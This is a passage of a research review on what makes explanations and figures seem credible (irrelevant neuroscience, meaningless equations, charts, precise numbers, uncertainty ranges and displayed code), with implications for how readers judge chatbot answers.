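Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants in total. The experiments used text and images, and measured outcomes ranging from ratings of satisfaction to the decisions of mock jurors. On average, neuroscience raised ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.25, 95% CI 0.18 to 0.31). If one person rated an explanation with neuroscience and another rated it without, the first would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience made no difference.

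The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new experiment of this kind rather than the average effect, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. If the true effect varies between settings along a bell curve, neuroscience would lower ratings in roughly one setting out of seven. Bennett and McLaughlin also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones, so the true average is probably below 0.25.

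They then found that the effect was larger for text than for images, which fits the failed replications. It was also larger when the same people judged material with and without neuroscience than when different people judged each. Finally, it was larger for ratings of satisfaction and of one's own understanding than for jury verdicts or ratings of how convincing something was.

These last two patterns matter for answers from AI systems. Chatbot users usually see a single answer, as in the experiments with smaller effects, while people voting on a site like *Search Arena* see two answers side by side, as in the experiments with larger effects. And if neuroscience increases satisfaction more than conviction, the average of 0.25 overstates its effect on trust.

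In a short summary of their work, Bennett and McLaughlin say that adding neuroscience to an explanation gives people a sense of understanding but doesn't objectively change how well they understand.

### Who responds to irrelevant neuroscience

The largest recent test is *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited through social media, websites and email lists. They had hoped for 1,000 participants and got usable ratings from 430. Each person rated explanations of up to four findings from the 2008 set, one explanation of each type, on the original scale from −3 to +3.

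Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small, because the bad explanations only restated the finding. Some people with years in academic neuroscience gave these restatements two or three points.

Neuroscience raised the ratings of people with little expertise, and its effect shrank as expertise grew. The researchers recorded expertise on a scale from 0, for people without a high school diploma, to 5, for postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Their model estimates the change in the log-odds of a higher rating. With their figures, the effect of adding neuroscience at a given level is approximately

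effect = 0.33 − 0.45 × (level − 2.22) / 1.45

where 2.22 is the average level and 1.45 its standard deviation. (The note to their table describes the coding of this variable the other way round, but only this direction matches the text.) At level 1, people with a high school diploma, the effect is about 0.7. That equals the effect of quality, which was also 0.7 and roughly doubles the odds of a higher rating. For these readers, an irrelevant sentence about the brain did as much for a text as replacing a restatement with a real explanation. At level 3, a degree in the natural sciences, the effect is about 0.1. At level 5 it is −0.5, so irrelevant neuroscience put the experts off.

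The formula assumes that the effect changes linearly with expertise, and there were only 37 people at the lowest level and 51 at the highest. The scale also mixes general education with knowledge of neuroscience, so it doesn't show which of them protects people.

Väth and colleagues didn't find that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones. Theirs is the second later study without this pattern, which had made the 2008 paper striking. Tal, writing for lawyers, had presented the pattern as a sign that a scientific appearance persuades most when a claim has weak support. Given the newer evidence, it seems more likely that neuroscience makes good and bad explanations more convincing by a similar amount.

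The same team had also run the curse-of-knowledge item as a classroom exercise at the University of Göttingen since 2008. There, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without and 0.07 with. The students thus rated the good explanation lower when it included irrelevant neuroscience, much as the experts had in 2008. (Elsewhere the paper gives different classroom averages, apparently because it swaps them with those from the online study, but the good explanation without neuroscience scores highest in both sets.) Results varied considerably between each year's classes, and the overall pattern emerged only after about 400 students.

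The effect extends beyond neuroscience. Väth and colleagues cite work by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, who found that people prefer explanations in several sciences when the explanations include irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them reported having a postgraduate degree (a master's in 88% of cases) and experience reading research.

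Each person read two abstracts from well-cited papers. One was about how a fishing and foraging people in the Torres Strait share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the chances of black and white job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, Eriksson added a final sentence. It said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation:

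`TPP = T0 − f·T0·df² − f·TP·df`

Eriksson adapted the sentence with the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100, and he subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from that of the one with the equation. Each abstract had the equation for half of the participants, so any difference in quality between the two abstracts should largely cancel out.

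| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The ranges are calculated from Eriksson's standard deviations. Adding the equation raised ratings by almost five points on average, and the increase differed significantly between fields. The effect was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

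Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the effect appeared in medicine because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract lists medicine with mathematics, science and technology as fields without the effect, but its results and discussion exclude only mathematics, science and technology, which seems to put medicine among the fields that showed it. The sample is too small to settle the question. The 16 doctors and other medical graduates gained 3.0 points, about halfway between the scientists and the humanities graduates, and the uncertainty range for their gain covers both groups' averages. A group that small would miss an effect as large as the one in the humanities more than half the time.

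Eriksson also could not check participants' degrees. More importantly, the added sentence told readers in words that the researchers had built a mathematical model, so readers could have rated the study higher because it seemed to contain more work, without being impressed by the symbols. A version with the same words and no equation would have tested this, and a version with a relevant equation would have measured the effect of validity. Eriksson notes that the difference between fields may come from something other than mathematical training.

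The evidence that equations have this effect comes almost entirely from these 200 people. The effect is plausible, given the much larger body of work on neuroscience, but the figures for single fields are too uncertain to quote with confidence.

Equations can also put readers off. *Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) found that, in ecology and evolution papers, each additional equation per page went with 28% fewer citations. This is a correlation, and papers full of equations also differ from others in subject. Fewer citations don't necessarily mean less trust, either. The two results are compatible if equations burden readers who have to use a paper but suggest quality to those who only have to grade an abstract. Väth and colleagues cite several experiments on technical language that point in a similar direction, including one on COVID-19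 vaccination, and conclude that clear, simple information is more effective in the end than pompous language.

### Charts and chemical formulas

In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab told participants in writing that a new drug had cut the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%. Half of them also saw a bar chart of the two percentages. The chart only repeated the text, so the researchers reasoned that any effect must come from its scientific look.

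Tal reports in The Jury Expert that, among 61 online participants, those who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.12 for those who didn't. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the others. In a second experiment, with 56 students and a smaller drop in illness, those who saw a chart agreed more strongly that the drug worked (5.75 against 4.66). In a third, 57 visitors to a shopping mall estimated how long an anti-inflammatory drug would last. Those who saw its chemical formula said about six hours, and the others said about four.

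The samples were small, and the results for the first rating and for the formula only just reached significance. A simpler explanation for the charts' effect is that two bars may help people grasp how large the drop is, in which case it would be reasonable to be more impressed by the drug.

*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) tested whether charts make claims about a drug more convincing by helping readers understand them. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking people half an hour later to recall the percentage drop, but people can remember a number without understanding it. Dragicevic and Jansen instead asked people to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. For a drop from 87% to 47%, the best answer is 11, since 20 × 47/87 ≈ 10.8.

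Dragicevic and Jansen expected to reproduce the finding that adding a chart makes people more likely to believe a drug works, and then to explain it. They failed to reproduce it in four experiments with 623 participants. In the first, 90% of people who saw no chart believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 87% of those who saw one. The next two experiments also found no sign that the chart was persuasive. For the fourth, they recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, the population of the first original experiment, in case the international samples had been the problem. In that experiment, the chart made people believe in the drug less.

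The chart did help understanding a little. In the first experiment, people who saw it made errors about two thirds as large as the errors of people who didn't (ratio 0.65, 95% CI 0.44 to 0.98). But the text in that experiment spelled out its numbers in words, which are harder to compare than digits. In the other three experiments, the version without a chart repeated the numbers as digits, and the chart no longer made a clear difference.

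Dragicevic and Jansen couldn't explain the failure to replicate, but the largest discrepancy they noticed was that their participants without a chart were far more convinced than Tal and Wansink's. In the repeat of the second experiment, these participants averaged 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for the original group without a chart and 5.75 for the original group with one. Perhaps something in the original setting made people unusually sceptical of the plain text, or the original group without a chart may by chance have included more sceptics, which can easily happen with about 30 people.

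Tal had also reported that charts were more persuasive to people who believed strongly in science. When Dragicevic and Jansen tested this in their fourth experiment, people who believed in science were more inclined to believe in the drug, but equally so with and without the chart.

The paper's reputation has also suffered because journals have retracted several of Wansink's other papers for problems such as duplicated material and unreliable data. *Blinded with Science* had not been retracted when Discover published *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018). Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the work himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results. A reanalysis can catch calculation errors, but it can't show that the effect would recur with new people. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an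 entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's study as the only replication attempt and marks it as failed.

Tal has described an unpublished experiment with 111 people in which charts again raised the ratings. But four experiments by independent researchers, with published data and several times as many participants, are stronger evidence. Dragicevic and Jansen did not repeat the experiment with the chemical formula, so that result still comes from a single experiment with 57 people.

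### What protects a reader

Only the effect of irrelevant neuroscience in text has been replicated across many laboratories. Before any allowance for publication bias, it is a quarter of a standard deviation, somewhat larger than the effects of citations in the experiments by Ding and colleagues (about a sixth) and by Li and Aral (about 0.08). The gap was narrower in the 2015 experiment that controlled for length, where neuroscience added about 0.13 standard deviations.

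General education doesn't seem to make people resistant. Students on a neuroscience course in 2008 were misled by irrelevant neuroscience, and Weisberg and colleagues note that they were more attracted to it than novices were. In the 2015 choice experiment, undergraduates were more easily misled than online workers. Eriksson's participants all reported postgraduate degrees. Those who resisted were mostly people who could judge the added material, such as neuroscience experts reading about the brain and science graduates looking at an equation.

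If that is right, the same person could be hard to fool in one subject and easy to fool in another. A neuroscientist might be as impressed by a meaningless equation as Eriksson's humanities graduates were. None of these experiments tested the same people on signs of rigor from both inside and outside their own field.

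## Are precise figures believed more than round ones?

People tend to assume that someone who gives an exact figure knows the subject, and in several experiments they followed precise advice more closely than rounded advice. The effect weakens or disappears when people doubt the source, and professionals sometimes think less of a seller for using extra digits. The experiments used human advisers, prices, forecasts and news text, so applying their results to AI answers is an inference.

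### Precision and accuracy

The precision of a figure is how fine a distinction it makes, and its accuracy is how close it is to the truth. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, illustrate the difference with two estimates of the height of Mount Everest, 9 km and 8,925 metres. The second is closer to the measured height they cite, 8,844.43 metres, with an error of 81 metres against 156. But because it is given to the nearest metre, it implies that the true height lies between 8,924.5 and 8,925.5 metres, which is false, while 9 km correctly implies a height between 8.5 and 9.5 km.

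A figure has spurious precision when it has more digits than the evidence supports. Suppose a town asks 40 residents whether they would use a new bus route, 27 say yes, and the town reports that "67.5% of residents" would use it. The figure describes the 40 people exactly, since 27/40 = 0.675. As an estimate for the whole town it is much looser, because a different 40 people would probably have given a different result. The standard error measures how much such results vary from sample to sample:

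standard error = √(0.675 × 0.325 / 40) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 53% to 82%. If one person had answered differently, the result would have been 65% or 70%. The ".5" in 67.5% comes from dividing 27 by 40 and gives no information about the rest of the town. The survey would need about 34,000 people to estimate the share to the nearest whole percentage point, and about 3.4 million to justify the decimal. "Roughly two thirds" fits the evidence, as does "27 of the 40 people we asked", which also shows how small the sample was.

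The decimal is therefore not evidence of rigor, even though the claim has some support. This problem is harder to spot than a link to an irrelevant page, because a reader who checks the arithmetic will find it correct.

### What exact answers suggest about a person

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people who give exact figures seem more confident. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013), a press report on their work, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions. Some answers were exact (2,611 miles) and others rounded (2,600 miles). The students judged the people who gave exact answers to be more confident.

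In a second experiment, 163 paid participants played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, guessing item prices with suggestions from an audience. Some audience members suggested round prices, such as $60, and others exact ones, such as $63. When choosing advisers for later rounds, the players preferred the people who had given exact prices.

These experiments concern perceived confidence, not real expertise, so a charlatan could exploit the effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that exact figures are also risky for the adviser. A specific answer is easier to get wrong, and some research in legal psychology suggests that people become more sceptical of someone who has been confidently wrong.

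One explanation for why precise figures suggest knowledge draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to say as much as the listener needs and to claim no more than they know. Listeners with these expectations will assume that someone who says "52 weeks" has a more definite schedule in mind than someone who says "a year".

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told 90 students that a construction project would take 1 year, 12 months or 52 weeks, and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The two dates were on average 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

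The choice of unit also affected decisions. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to imagine renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike through difficult terrain. The cheaper device's battery was described as lasting "up to 2 hours" or "up to 120 minutes", and the more expensive device's battery lasted an hour longer. When battery life was given in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, compared with 26% when it was given in hours. A separate group expected the "2 hours" battery to last 89 minutes, just short of the hike's length, and the "120 minutes" battery to last 106.

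If people draw these conclusions because they assume that the speaker is careful and honest, the effect should vanish when they have reason to doubt that. In another experiment, 128 people read that a new type of car would go on sale in 2 years or in 104 weeks. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, those who read "2 years" expected any delay to last 17.6 months, and those who read "104 weeks" expected 9.6. When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the estimates were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that was not significant. The unit also stopped mattering when the promise to end a blackout came from a power company with a history of falsifying its financial reports.

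These two tests were small, with about 32 people per group in the first and 16 in the second. They are fairly good evidence that doubt weakens the effect, but they are too small to show that doubt removes it entirely.

### A chatbot as speaker or procedure

Grice's norms apply to people choosing what to say, so an exact figure that nobody chose should not have the same influence. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested this with 112 people online. Participants saw that a DVD drive sold for $29.75 or $30 and estimated what the shop had paid for it. Half were told this was a major retailer's price. The others picked three retailers from a list, and a computer program appeared to fetch the prices and calculate the average.

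| Where the price came from | Estimated cost, below a price of $29.75 | Estimated cost, below a price of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer | $4.70 | $8.20 |
| A program that averaged three prices | $8.10 | $7.60 |

People stayed closer to the exact price when a retailer had set it. When the program reported it, the extra digits made no difference.

However, the experiment changed the kind of number as well as its source. A retailer sets its own price, so participants may have taken $29.75 as a sign that it worked the price out closely from its costs. An average of three prices will often be uneven, whatever the shops paid. Participants may have ignored the digits for that reason rather than because a machine produced them. Each group also had only about 28 people, and the difference between the two sources was close to the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.04).

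Precision also matters only when the figure is relevant to the question. In a second study, people read that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth for shooting accuracy, had made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Those who saw the exact figure guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth, while those who saw the round one guessed 41.0%. The exact figure made no significant difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th.

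Readers may treat a chatbot as a speaker, because it answers in full sentences and adapts to the question, or as a procedure that looks things up and calculates. If they treat it as a speaker, "47.3%" should convince them more than "about half". If they treat it as a procedure, the decimal should add little, although they might trust a calculated figure for other reasons, especially if the chatbot shows the code behind it. Readers who distrust chatbots could react as people did to the fan website, which was no more convincing when it gave exact figures.

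Neither Zhang and Schwarz nor Jerez-Fernandez and her colleagues tested AI answers. Their results make it plausible that an exact figure from a chatbot persuades people, but don't show which of these reactions is most common.

### When extra digits don't help

Even a human source can be too precise. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five experiments in which 1,320 experts and amateurs negotiated over houses, jewellery, cars and jobs. In the first, 230 people from outside the property business and 223 estate agents looked at a house listing and stated the most they would pay. Some saw a price of €980,000, while others saw prices with up to eight exact digits, such as €978,781.63.

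The amateurs were willing to pay more the more exact the price was. The most the estate agents would pay rose with moderate precision, then fell as the price became more exact. The researchers found that experts took excessive precision as a sign of incompetence, unless the seller gave reasons for the price that made the seller seem competent. The evidence that experts and amateurs respond differently to increasing precision is moderate, since the tests for this in the first two experiments fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Still, the experts' reaction resembles that of the neuroscientists who rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

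Negotiators have a reason to distrust each other's figures that people seeking advice usually lack, so experiments on advice are closer to the situation of someone consulting a chatbot. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment with 195 people. They followed advice more as it became more precise, though the relationship was not strong, and very precise advice did not backfire. Those who thought the advice was of higher quality also followed it more.

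Official figures may be an exception. In survey experiments, about 1,500 Danish adults generally had no more confidence in exact forecasts and policy targets than in round ones. They had slightly less confidence in growth forecasts with three decimal places than in a forecast of 1.5%.

A related claim is that forecasters gain credibility by giving a percentage instead of a word such as "unlikely". Earlier experiments by Jenkins and colleagues supported this, but mainly for forecasts of unlikely events that then happened. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also tested the other combinations of likelihood and outcome. They asked 258 people, and later another 601, to imagine that a financial adviser had described a stock's chance of rising substantially, in words or as a percentage. Participants then learned how the stock had performed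 and rated the adviser.

| The forecast | What happened | More credible adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance ("unlikely", or about 20% to 25%) | The stock rose | The one who gave a percentage |
| Low chance | The stock fell | The one who said "unlikely" |
| High chance ("likely", or about 70% to 75%) | Either | No significant difference |

Collins and Mandel argue that calling a stock "unlikely" to rise sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit if it falls and the blame if it rises. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous, so on this account the percentage protects a forecaster by making the recommendation less clear rather than by making the forecast look rigorous. A rise doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because a stock with a 20% chance of rising should rise one time in five. Jenkins and colleagues also found no significant difference in credibility before people knew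 the outcome, which is when most readers have to judge an answer.

### Is it reasonable to trust exact figures?

People believe precise figures more than round ones to some extent, and people do tend to be more accurate when they are more precise. Welsh and colleagues gave 40 people a list of 40 facts to read, each with a four-digit number, and then asked about 20 of them. None of the true answers ended in a zero, but about half of the answers people gave did, apparently because they rounded when they weren't sure.

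The researchers calculated the correlation between the precision and accuracy of each person's answers. It averaged 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and was positive for 29 of the 40 people. Precision still weakly predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for how confident people said they were. So a listener has a reason, though a weak one, to trust "2,611" a little more than "2,600".

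Seven of the 40 people never rounded. Their errors averaged 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they reported slightly less confidence. Welsh and colleagues suggest that these people typed plausible final digits when they didn't know them. Seven people are too few for a firm comparison, but they show how the inference can fail, because exact digits are informative only if people leave them out when unsure.

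If a chatbot writes "47.3%" both when it has copied the figure from a study and when it has generated a likely-looking number, readers can't tell from the decimal which it did. Readers who learned from other people to associate exact figures with knowledge would then be applying a sensible habit to a source that also gives exact figures when it has no basis for them.

### What a stated range costs in trust

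A writer can avoid spurious precision by giving a range, but may worry that readers will trust the number less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this on 5,780 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments and one on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third added a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The average ratings across the three topics were:

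| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point. The range lowered it by 0.21 points, which was not quite significant (95% CI −0.43 to 0.01), and did not affect trust in the writers.

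That small loss of trust in the number is probably real, because it reappeared in a much larger follow-up. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. The range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but not its source. A second study with 2,309 people in the UK found a similarly minimal effect for projections of future deaths.

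Averages of this kind can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Readers seem to notice that a number has a range without paying much attention to the range's width. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People trusted the number slightly more with the narrow range than with the original, but neither differed clearly from the widest. They may not have known whether 71,000 either way is a lot of uncertainty about unemployment. Similarly, readers of AI answers trusted an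 answer more when it had citations but hardly reacted to where the links went.

It would be a mistake to treat every loss of trust as a cost. If the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 34%, a reader should trust 17% less than a well-established figure. (These ranges describe the number itself, unlike a percentage that shows how confident an AI system is in its answer.)

When people can compare ranges, they may prefer a narrow one that is wrong. Zhang and Schwarz cite a 1995 experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–$20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", even though the true value, $22.5 billion, fell only within the second. A writer who gives an honest but wide range may therefore lose readers to a competitor who gives a narrow one.

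### Round numbers are easier to remember

Extra digits can also leave readers with a less accurate idea of the quantity. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), 1,047 people read three extracts from news stories. One group read, for example, that 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants had received offers from the University of California, while the other read that 30,000 of 40,000 had. Both groups then had to recall the numbers and make estimates from them, such as the percentage of applicants who received offers. Answers from both groups counted as approximately correct if they were within 10% of the value from the exact figures.

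| Task | Approximately correct, exact numbers | Approximately correct, round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the numbers | 49% | 68% |
| Estimating from them | 27% | 60% |

The people who read less precise numbers gave more accurate answers, but the researchers had chosen and adjusted the figures so that rounding never changed them by more than 10%. Rounding to one significant digit can distort other numbers much more (1,490 becomes 1,000), and the benefit would then shrink or reverse.

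Nguyen and colleagues measured memory and estimation, not trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers believed the round figures less. In a separate survey of 72 people, about 80% thought that two or three leading digits, as in "5.25 million" for 5,252,454, balanced precision and readability well. When a second survey wrote the options out in full, such as 5,250,000, people wanted more exact digits in larger numbers.

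Some people who publish figures have worried that a round number would look like a guess. Nguyen and colleagues recount that a team measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded it.

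## Does showing the code make a result more believable?

Showing the code behind a result probably makes readers believe it more, but there is much less evidence for this than for the effect of citations. The closest test is a pair of small experiments in which the code shown was always the code for the statement beside it. Nobody seems to have tested whether irrelevant code would have the same effect.

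Displayed code shows only that a person or program wrote out a calculation. If the output appears too, the calculation probably ran. The reader still has to check whether the code used the right data, whether the calculation answers the question, and whether the sentence reporting the result is correct. In the invented heart study, the arithmetic was right, but someone had typed in the rates by hand. In the next example, which comes from a real chatbot, the problem is in the sentence reporting the result.

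### A sound calculation and a misleading sentence

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simplified from a real session with Google's Gemini app. A product manager uploads an online shop's page-visit records and asks whether international customers on mobile phones run into difficulties. Gemini writes and runs some Python, picks out South Africa, and answers that the shop mainly loses customers between filling a cart and starting to check out, "where 31.30% of users abandon their sessions".

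One piece of the code calculates that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in their cart. Another calculates that 36% started to check out, and subtracts this from 67.3% to get 31.3%. The result is a share of all these visitors, including those who never put anything in a cart.

Suppose there were 1,000 visitors, of whom 673 filled a cart and 360 went on to the checkout. The 313 who left in between are 31.3% of all visitors, but about 46.5% (313/673) of those who filled a cart. Because the sentence is about the step from cart to checkout, many readers would take 31.30% as a share of those who filled a cart, and think that fewer than a third of customers leave at this step when nearly half do.

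The code has no bug, and anyone who reran it would get 31.3 again, but it's unclear which users the words "of users" refer to. To notice this, the manager would have to click "Show code", find the two percentages in separate pieces of Python and work out what each is a percentage of. Law and colleagues point out that this is laborious even for programmers, and the manager in their example can't program.

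### Linking a number to its steps

Law and colleagues instead show the steps behind each number when the reader hovers over it. Their chatbot builds a table from nine kinds of operation rather than writing its own Python. Each row is a group of visits, such as those from mobile phones, and a filter can narrow every group, for example to visits from South Africa. Each column calculates something for each group, such as the share of visits that reach each stage of a purchase. Each cell stores the steps that produced it and their results, and every result has its own identifier.

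The chatbot tags each claim in its answer with the identifiers of the results it is based on. It can also combine identifiers with arithmetic, so the tag for 31.30% is the cart result minus the checkout result. Hovering over the number opens a panel that shows the two filters, the stages of the purchase, the two results (67.3% and 36%), and the subtraction.

A reader who can't program can now see that both percentages refer to all South African mobile visitors, but the panel doesn't correct the sentence. Law and colleagues also built a version that checks claims against the data and colours them blue if correct and red if not. In their example, "20% of users abandon their sessions" turns red because the calculated figure is 31.3%. Gemini's original sentence would presumably turn blue, since the number matches. The language model also chooses which results to attach to each claim, so it could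 attach the wrong ones.

### Two experiments with 90 people each

In their first experiment, Law and colleagues used ten correct statements from their chatbot's analysis of a public dataset on online shopping. They recruited 90 people through Prolific whose work involved data analysis and assigned 30 to each of three groups. One group saw only the statements. The second also saw four pieces of Python, with comments and printed output, that together produced all ten figures. The third saw the panel of steps for each statement. Participants rated the accuracy of each statement from −3 to +3, then rated the chatbot's reliability and their own understanding of the steps it had taken.

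The second experiment repeated this with 90 new people and errors in four of the ten statements. Two statements misreported a correct result. One of them said the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the code's result was 1,844. The other two errors came from analyses that left out a filter. For example, one statement gave email's share of traffic among people aged 45 to 70 as 45%, which was the share for all ages. In the group with linked steps, red highlighting marked each wrong claim and the mismatch in its panel.

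| Measure | No explanation | Code | Linked steps | Overall χ² | Code against none | Steps against none | Steps against code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, all correct** | | | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 | 40.80 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.33 |
| Reliability | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 27.27 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.12 |
| Understanding | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 | 13.99 | p = 0.22 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.033 |
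| **Second experiment, four wrong** | | | | | | | |
| Accuracy of correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 | 40.56 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.12 |
| Accuracy of wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 | 57.17 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 8.74 | p = 0.13 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.014 |
| Understanding | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 9.93 | p = 0.022 | p = 0.022 | p = 0.32 |

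The χ² column is for a Kruskal–Wallis test of whether the three groups differ at all. They did on every measure, and the weakest result was for reliability in the second experiment (p = 0.013).

In Law and colleagues' first experiment, code raised the rated accuracy of correct statements by about 1.5 points. Li and Aral found that references raised trust by 0.09 points on a scale of the same length. The two figures aren't really comparable, because Law and colleagues asked people to rate each statement "based on the above information", and someone with no information has good reason to stay near the middle of the scale. The gain shows that code convinced people who were weighing it as evidence, but it probably overstates how much code sways someone skimming an answer.

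In the first experiment, people who saw the code believed the statements much more, but they didn't report a significantly better understanding of the chatbot's steps. That is what we'd expect if readers take code as a sign of rigor. But they may also have ignored the Python, found the same figure in the printed output and reasonably taken that as confirmation. In the second experiment, though, code did improve understanding.

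Code made the wrong statements less believable. People who saw no explanation rated them 1.63 on average, higher than the correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. With code, the average rating fell to 0.03, but that was only to the middle of the scale. One participant wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". Law and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. The misreported results were probably easier to catch, since a reader could compare 2,000 with 1,844, whereas catching the others meant noticing that a line of code was missing.

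The group shown linked steps did far better on wrong statements, averaging −2.17, but it was also the only group that saw red highlighting. The researchers had planted the errors, so the highlighting was always right. A real checker would miss some errors and flag some correct claims. No group saw the steps without highlighting, so we can't tell how much the steps contributed. The highlighting also changed people's view of the chatbot. Those who saw it rated the chatbot's reliability 0.77, while those who saw code rated it 1.80, although the chatbot got four in ten statements wrong for both groups.

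With 30 people in each group, the experiments could miss differences of moderate size. The paper gives 90 as the number needed to detect a medium effect, but the standard calculation for three groups gives nearly 160. The comparisons between code and linked steps on correct statements are therefore inconclusive. Two of the five researchers, including the first author, work for the company Adaptive Machines, and the team was evaluating its own technique. The paper does report the measures on which that technique did no better than code. It also states that participants rated accuracy but made no decisions, so the experiments measure trust but not reliance.

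### Readers who can follow the code and readers who can't

Only readers who know Python can check the calculation; the rest have to go by how the code looks or match the printed figures. In the groups that saw code, 17 of 30 people in the first experiment and 16 of 30 in the second described themselves as beginners or had never coded. Law and colleagues did not analyse them separately, so the averages could combine two quite different reactions.

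*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) best describes how such readers behave. Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people at a large software company judge an AI assistant's analyses, most of which contained errors. Participants could see the assistant's plain-language explanation, its code, and the data at each stage. Thirteen of the 22 were at most somewhat comfortable with programming.

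In 41 of 52 attempts, participants began by following the assistant's procedure. This helped some find mistakes, including one who wasn't very comfortable with Python and used the code comments to translate the steps into familiar data operations. But it led two others to accept wrong answers. One was checking how many items bought in November had been returned. The assistant had counted units, but the question was about distinct products. The participant went through the data by hand, but used the assistant's explanation and code to decide what the answer should look like, and accepted the answer because it matched. The same could easily happen with the 31.30%, because a reader who repeats Gemini's subtraction will get Gemini's figure.

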